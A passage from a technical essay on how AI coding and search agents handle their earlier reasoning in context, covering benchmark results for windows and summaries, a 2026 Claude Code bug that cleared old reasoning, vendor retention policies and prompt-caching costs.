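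This must happen to some extent. But an agent that samples its tokens also varies its path from run to run without any edits, so an edit's effect can only be detected if it is larger than that variation. The baseline used more tokens than every other version, even the one that lost just 5% of its reasoning tokens, which again suggests that the baseline was the unusual run.

The benchmark therefore doesn't refute the controlled tests, which are too small to outweigh it. Both results could be right, because an agent that never keeps its reasoning works out what it needs at each step, while the evidence is recent. An agent that loses its reasoning halfway through a task also loses conclusions it reached long ago and hasn't yet used.

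### Windows and summaries

Many harnesses shorten the whole history, including actions and results. A *sliding window* keeps only the most recent part, while a *periodic summary* replaces older material with a short account of it. Wang and colleagues report results for both on a fixed set of 40 tasks.

| Rule for the history | Score | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Everything kept | 67.5 | 1.89 million |
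| Window, size 5 | 56.4 | 2.95 million |
| Window, size 10 | 62.1 | 1.98 million |
| Window, size 20 | 68.7 | 2.02 million |
| Summary, interval 3 | 60.5 | 2.21 million |
| Summary, interval 5 | 70.2 | 2.37 million |
| Predictable reasoning removed | 70.3 | 2.02 million |

With 40 tasks, differences of 2 or 3 points are too small to be meaningful. The steady fall in scores as the window shrinks is more believable. The smallest window also used 56% more tokens than the full history, even though each call should have been shorter. The agent probably kept reopening files because it could no longer see their contents.

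Small windows can work very well on other tasks. In *Less Context, Better Agents*, Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 enter hotel bills into Microsoft's accounting software, one charge at a time, until no money was left to allocate. They ran 50 tasks five times under each rule.

| | Full history | Last 5 tool calls | Last 5 and a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills completed | 71.0% | 79.0% | 91.6% |
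| Standard deviation between runs | 4.4 points | 8.2 points | 1.7 points |
| Failures from outdated information | 34 | 6 | 4 |
| Failures from stopping too early | 9 | 18 | 3 |
| All failures | 73 | 53 | 21 |

After each action, the software returned a snapshot of the whole form. For one bill of $333.05, the form showed $194.95 remaining after the agent entered the room rate of $138.10, but the full history still contained the earlier snapshot showing $333.05. Acting on old snapshots like this caused nearly half of the failures with the full history. The window eliminated most of these failures, but the agent then lost track of its progress and stopped early twice as often. Adding a short summary of recently removed calls fixed this and made results vary much less from run to run, while using 3% more tokens.

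The window worked here because the latest snapshot contained nearly everything the agent needed. The old snapshots were out of date, whereas a source file read 20 steps ago may still be accurate and useful. Lodha and colleagues removed tool calls and results and didn't test the effect of old reasoning, but the pattern fits the externalised-state explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less to gain because it already completed 88% of the bills without a window. It reached 92% with the window and 94.5% with both the window and the summary.

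Search agents need to shorten their histories because web pages fill the context quickly. In the search evaluations in *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, the harness cleared the earlier history from time to time. *COMPASS* (Wan, Ling and colleagues, 2025) instead used a separate model to write briefs on what had worked, what had failed and what remained uncertain. Giving a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent a tool for managing its context raised its BrowseComp score from 26.4% to 29.8%. The full system reached 35.4%, but it also included a model that checked for mistakes and could interrupt the agent, so the briefs may account for only part of the gain.

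#### Choosing which steps to keep

The companion paper's method, GEM, keeps or removes whole steps. It always keeps the four latest steps, recent errors, and steps that seem to have changed a file or to be relevant to the goal. It then adds the steps that differ most from those already kept. On the 260 tasks, Wang and colleagues report 21% fewer tokens and almost the same average score (70.2 against 69.9).

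Another test measured how many of the three past steps most similar to the agent's next action each rule would keep. GEM kept 78% of them. Keeping the same number of the most recent steps retained 76%, so recency accounts for nearly all of GEM's result on this measure. However, similarity to the next action is only a rough guide to what the agent needed.

Using fewer tokens may not save money. Providers can reuse computation for the unchanged beginning of a history, and often charge less for those *cached* tokens. GEM cut cached input from 2.60 to 1.82 million tokens per task, but because the edited history no longer matched the cache, uncached input rose from 49,000 to 201,000. If a cached token costs a tenth as much as an uncached one, GEM raises the input bill by about 24%. It lowers the bill only if a cached token costs more than about a fifth of the full price.

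### Compaction that keeps later behaviour unchanged

A summary can be accurate and still leave out what the model needs next. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, Cao and Xie (2026) trained a summariser to avoid this by writing summaries from which the reasoning model would continue much as it would have with the full trace.

One method trains a summariser to shorten a model's earlier reasoning. It takes the first 4,096 tokens of the model's reasoning on a problem and samples several continuations. It then replaces the older part of the trace with a summary and measures the probability the model now assigns to the same continuations. If a token had a probability of 0.8 after the full trace and 0.4 after the summary, the difference in log-probability is ln(0.4/0.8), or −0.69. The summariser's reward is a weighted average of these differences,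 so it learns to keep the drops in probability small. Training requires no correct answers and no stronger model.

Cao and Xie's reward gave more weight to tokens that the full trace predicted better than its ending alone did. The last few sentences of a trace predict the next few very well, so an unweighted reward would mostly have taught the summariser to copy the end.

In one test, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters had to solve 64 unrelated multiplications in a row. Every 2,048 tokens, the researchers replaced its reasoning with at most 256 tokens of text.

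| What replaced the earlier reasoning | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing (full trace kept) | 46.9% |
| Last 256 tokens | 74.0% |
| Untrained summary and last 128 tokens | 72.9% |
| Trained summary and last 128 tokens | 82.2% |
| Exact note of progress and last 128 tokens | 87.5% |

With the full trace in context, accuracy on the last problems fell below 5%. The later problems didn't depend on the earlier ones, so the old reasoning was a distraction, except that it showed the model where it was in the list. Replacing the trace with a copy of its end worked as well as replacing it with an ordinary summary. Trained summaries did better, probably because 90% of them stated which problems were finished, compared with 52% of untrained ones. The best replacement was a plain note of what was done and what came next, which supports the hypothesis that the useful part of old reasoning is a short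 list of conclusions.

On harder mathematics and logic puzzles, the trained summariser beat ordinary reasoning in all nine settings, by up to 7.7 points with a budget of 32,000 tokens. With 128,000 tokens, it gained 10 points on recent AIME problems. The models were small and used no tools, and stronger models may lose less from a long trace.

The method would need some changes to work for agents. An agent's next steps depend on tool results that don't exist yet, so training would have to run sampled actions, or at least compare which actions the agent would choose. The reward also doesn't distinguish sound conclusions from mistaken ones. If the full trace would lead the agent to keep rewriting the rounding code because it had wrongly ruled out the cache, a summary with a perfect score would lead it to do the same.

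## What deployed agents show

In March 2026, a bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began deleting earlier reasoning from users' sessions, and users noticed. MiniMax's engineers had removed earlier reasoning in roughly the same way on benchmark tasks, but the bug affected work on real projects.

### The Claude Code fault

Claude Code normally keeps its reasoning in the history, so that at later steps the model still has its reasons for earlier edits and commands. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains how this broke. To save money, the company's service stores its computation for a history and reuses it at the next call. It deletes the stored computation after a period of inactivity, so when a user returns to an old session, it has to process the whole history again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* relays an extreme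 example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user with 900,000 tokens of context takes an hour's break and their next message consumes a significant part of their usage allowance.

On March 26, Anthropic shipped a change to make resuming an idle session cheaper. Claude Code was supposed to clear the old reasoning once after an hour of idleness, then go back to sending the full history. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn of the session. A message sent while the agent was in the middle of its tool calls started a new turn, so the agent also lost the reasoning behind the work it was doing.

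Suppose the user in the invoice example had taken a long break earlier in the session, and had typed "check the refunds too" while the agent was at step 11. The agent would have reached step 12 with its edits and the failing tests still in context, but without its conclusion that the cache wasn't the cause.

Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices, and Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. These symptoms are about what you'd expect from an agent that has a record of its past actions but not of the reasoning behind them.

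Apart from its trigger, the faulty behaviour was close to a normal default. Claude Code used a setting that keeps only the latest turn's reasoning, and Anthropic's *context editing* guide listed this as the service's default in November 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still works that way. The fault affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which may have depended more on their old reasoning than earlier models did. Alternatively, users of the earlier models may never have seen them work with old reasoning kept in context.

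### A natural experiment with few measurements

The Claude Code fault came fairly close to a natural experiment, in which an accident sorts people or things into groups that a researcher could otherwise have assigned at random. The same models did the same kind of work with and without their old reasoning, depending on whether someone had left the session idle for an hour.

For most of that time, though, Claude Code's default reasoning effort was also lower. Anthropic had reduced it from high to medium on March 4 and did not restore it until April 7.

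| Dates in 2026 | Default effort | Old reasoning after an idle hour |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to March 25 | Medium | Kept |
| March 26 to April 6 | Medium | Cleared at every turn |
| April 7 to April 9 | High | Cleared at every turn |
| From April 10 | High | Kept |

The fault was therefore the only known problem for just three days. Lost reasoning, lower effort or both could have caused a complaint from late March. Lower effort may also have made the fault's effects worse, because an agent that has lost its earlier reasoning needs to think more to recover it.

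By Anthropic's dates, the third change came later, although InfoQ's headline describes all three as overlapping. From April 16 to April 20, an instruction limited the models to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in most final responses. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with this instruction, the only measured loss Anthropic published for any of the three changes. That result does not measure the effect of deleting reasoning.

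Anthropic's records could support a much better estimate by showing how task completion changed when the fault began, both in sessions with an idle hour and in the rest. Directly comparing completion rates between the two groups would be misleading because sessions with an idle hour are probably longer and harder. If the share of tasks completed fell from 60% to 50% in sessions with an idle hour, and from 70% to 68% in the rest, the 2-point fall would reflect changes that affected all sessions, and the other 8 points would be the estimated effect of the fault. March 4 to March 25 would be a good "before" period because the default effort was already medium. Anthropic has not published the success rates needed for this calculation.

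The company didn't reproduce the complaints at first, either in its own use of the product or in its evaluations, and it took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. I wouldn't read much into that, because the fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and there is little reason to include such a session in an automated test. An unrelated change in how Claude Code displays thinking also suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, so it is hard to know how many users lost their agent's reasoning.

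InfoQ also describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Lower effort would explain these changes at least as well as lost reasoning would, so the audit doesn't isolate the fault either.

### The change in default effort

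Anthropic lowered the default effort level because Opus 4.6 at high effort sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In the company's internal tests, medium effort did slightly worse on most tasks and was much faster. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added a notice at startup and a visible effort selector, but most people stayed on medium, and the company eventually restored high as the default. When it released Opus 4.7 later in April, it set that model's default one level above high.

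This is decent evidence about what programmers want but weaker evidence about how much effort helps, because people with hard problems had the most reason to complain, and people whose simple tasks got faster probably didn't write in. The reversal still fits the effort studies, in which higher settings usually raised average success.

Google moved its default the other way, from high in the previous Flash model to medium. Loeber's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Developer Guide* reports the change and recommends medium for most tasks, including complex coding. The two companies aren't necessarily disagreeing, since "medium" means something different in each model. The Claude Code case suggests that the default matters a lot, because most users never change it.

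### What current products keep

An agent can reread its old reasoning only if the harness sends it back and the service then puts it into the model's context. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't reveal the raw text. They return it encrypted, and the harness has to include it in the next call. The table shows what happens to the reasoning by default when the harness returns it correctly.

| Models | While tool calls continue | After the user's next message |
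|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models | Kept | Kept |
| Earlier Claude models | Kept | Removed |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models | Kept | Kept |
| Earlier OpenAI reasoning models | Kept | Removed |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash and later | Kept | Kept |
| DeepSeek-V4, when using tools | Kept | Kept |
| GLM-4.7, Qwen 3.6 and Qwen 3.8 | Kept | Depends on a setting |

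Deployed agents are keeping more of their earlier reasoning in context. In 2025, they usually kept it only within a request, but the newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all keep it across requests.

Anthropic requires a harness for Claude to return the model's reasoning while tool calls continue, and recommends returning all of it afterwards. The service then removes whatever the model doesn't use. Anthropic also states in its documentation that keeping old reasoning has "no negative effect on model performance", but gives no data. It would be surprising if this held for every model and task, given how much wrong drafts in the context hurt the models in the contextual-drag experiments.

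OpenAI lets developers choose whether a model keeps reasoning from only the current turn or from all turns in context, on models that support both. The choice has an effect only if the request gives the service the earlier reasoning, either by resending the whole history or by referring to a stored response. According to OpenAI's *conversation state* guide, the company stores responses for 30 days by default, but this limit doesn't apply to responses attached to a "conversation" object. The older Chat Completions interface drops reasoning between calls.

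Google calls its encrypted packages "thought signatures". According to Google's *Thought signatures*, a request to a Gemini 3 model fails if the harness omits a required signature from a tool call in the current turn. The service doesn't check earlier turns, so a harness can lose all the reasoning from them without seeing an error. Google Cloud's *thought signatures* guide adds that signatures never expire, so an agent can resume an old session with its reasoning intact. The guide advises developers to send either the full history, including thoughts and tool calls, or none of it, because a partial history may lower performance.

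Developers who run open-weight models have more control over whether earlier reasoning stays in context. Fireworks, which hosts such models, lets them keep reasoning only within a user's request or across requests. For Qwen 3.6 and 3.8, the default is set in the model's own template. Fireworks also advises customers who train models with it to use the same rule in service as in training. That's sensible as long as nobody knows how much of the harm from stripping reasoning comes from the unfamiliar format.

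#### Reasoning that disappears when the history changes

The newest closed models tie each piece of reasoning to the text before it. If a harness edits an earlier message, Claude Fable 5.2 rejects the request unless the developer has agreed to let the service drop the affected reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models drop the affected reasoning without an error. Anthropic and OpenAI do this to prevent *distillation*, in which someone uses one model's output to train another. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a user could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the conversation before an encrypted block.

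A harness that shortens an old tool result to save space may, as a side effect, remove the reasoning that follows it. Anthropic warns that dropping reasoning can significantly increase the number of tokens the model writes. OpenAI warns in its *deployment checklist* that the model may repeat work, and that its answers may get worse if it can't recover what it had worked out. Neither company gives figures, but both warnings match the externalised-state explanation.

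An agent can also lose its earlier reasoning when it changes models. Claude Opus 5.5 can't read reasoning from Claude Fable 5.1, so an agent that switches from Fable to the cheaper Opus mid-task continues without it. Reasoning does carry over from Opus to Fable on Anthropic's own service. OpenAI's models can reuse reasoning only within the same family, and lose it if the user moves to a less capable model.

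### Gains that developers report

In May 2025, OpenAI reported that passing a model's earlier reasoning back to it after tool calls improved SWE-bench results by about 3% with the same prompt and setup. In September, OpenAI's *Why we built the Responses API* (Coffey and Mital, 2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 5% better on TAUBench, a customer-service benchmark, through the Responses API than through the older Chat Completions API. Coffey and Mital attribute the whole gain to preserved reasoning.

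Both posts were written to persuade developers to switch to the newer interface. Neither gives the underlying scores or the number of runs, and it isn't clear whether the gains are percentage points or relative improvements. A 3% gain on SWE-bench could easily be due to chance if it comes from a single run.

The software result is close to MiniMax's 2.2 points on a version of the same benchmark. The two companies' customer service results differ widely, with 5% for GPT-5 and 23 points for MiniMax-M2 on a successor to TAUBench. OpenAI had trained its models to work without earlier reasoning in ordinary conversation, which may have made GPT-5 less sensitive to losing it, but the benchmarks and models differ too much to tell whether this explains the gap.

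Google says that keeping reasoning improves performance on tasks such as debugging and restructuring code, but Loeber's guide gives no numbers.

### What it costs to keep

If an agent writes 500 tokens of reasoning at each of 100 steps and the harness keeps all of it, the context ends up with 50,000 tokens of reasoning. The model also has to process each step's reasoning again at every later step, which adds 500 × (100 × 99)/2, or about 2.5 million tokens, over the whole run.

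*Prompt caching*, which reuses stored computation for the unchanged beginning of a history, makes this much cheaper. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price to read a cached token, according to its prompt caching guide. Adding text to the cache can cost extra. For example, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal price for it on GPT-5.6 and later models.

At those two prices, each trace costs 1.25 times the normal price the first time it returns and a tenth of the normal price every time after that. The 2.5 million tokens then cost as much as about 304,000 ordinary input tokens, about an eighth of the price without caching. Even with caching, the 50,000 tokens count towards the context limit and can distract the model.

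Removing the reasoning saves this money only if the agent doesn't write much more to compensate. The table shows how much extra reasoning per step would cancel the saving, assuming an output token costs five times as much as an input token.

| | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens reread | 95,000 | 2,475,000 |
| Extra tokens per step that cancel the saving, without caching | 950 | 4,950 |
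| Extra tokens per step that cancel the saving, with caching | About 200 | About 610 |

In a 100-step run with caching, stripping old reasoning stops saving money once the agent writes about 1,110 tokens per step instead of 500. This seems plausible because DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote about four times as much new reasoning in one test where Wang and colleagues deleted its old traces. On a short task, the agent would have to write only 40% more to cancel the savings.

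### How stripping breaks the cache

A cache can be reused only up to the first difference between the new text and the stored text. The model must process everything after that point again, even if most of it is unchanged.

Stripping doesn't cause this problem if the harness removes each trace as soon as the agent has acted, because the history then grows only by actions and results, and its beginning stays the same. The problem arises when a harness keeps reasoning for a while and removes it later, for example when it retains reasoning within a request and drops it once the user sends a new message.

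Suppose each of the agent's 100 steps also produced 1,500 tokens of actions and results, for a total history of 200,000 tokens. If the harness keeps everything when the user makes a new request, reading the history from the cache costs as much as 20,000 ordinary tokens. If it removes the reasoning, only 150,000 tokens remain, but almost none of them match the cache because the first deletion is near the beginning. Processing and storing them again costs as much as 187,500 ordinary tokens, more than nine times as much as keeping everything. Each later call then saves the equivalent of 5,000 ordinary tokens, so recovering the extra cost takes another 34 calls.

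OpenAI saw a similar effect in its own tests in 2025, when moving from Chat Completions to the newer interface raised the cached share of input from 40% to 80%. Cached tokens for its o4-mini model cost 75% less than uncached ones, so a change of that size would cut the input bill by about 43%. Coffey and Mital later wrote of "40–80% better cache utilization", which is a smaller claim than the 100% improvement from 40% to 80%. The two interfaces may differ in other ways that affect caching, so preserved reasoning may not account for all of the increase.

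The same arithmetic explains why Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning after an hour's break. By then the cache is empty, so the service has to process the history again anyway. In the example, the first call would cost the equivalent of 250,000 tokens with the reasoning and 187,500 without it, a quarter less. But the faulty version kept removing reasoning after the user had returned and the cache had filled again, which caused more cache misses. Anthropic believes this is why some users also complained that their usage limits ran out faster than expected.
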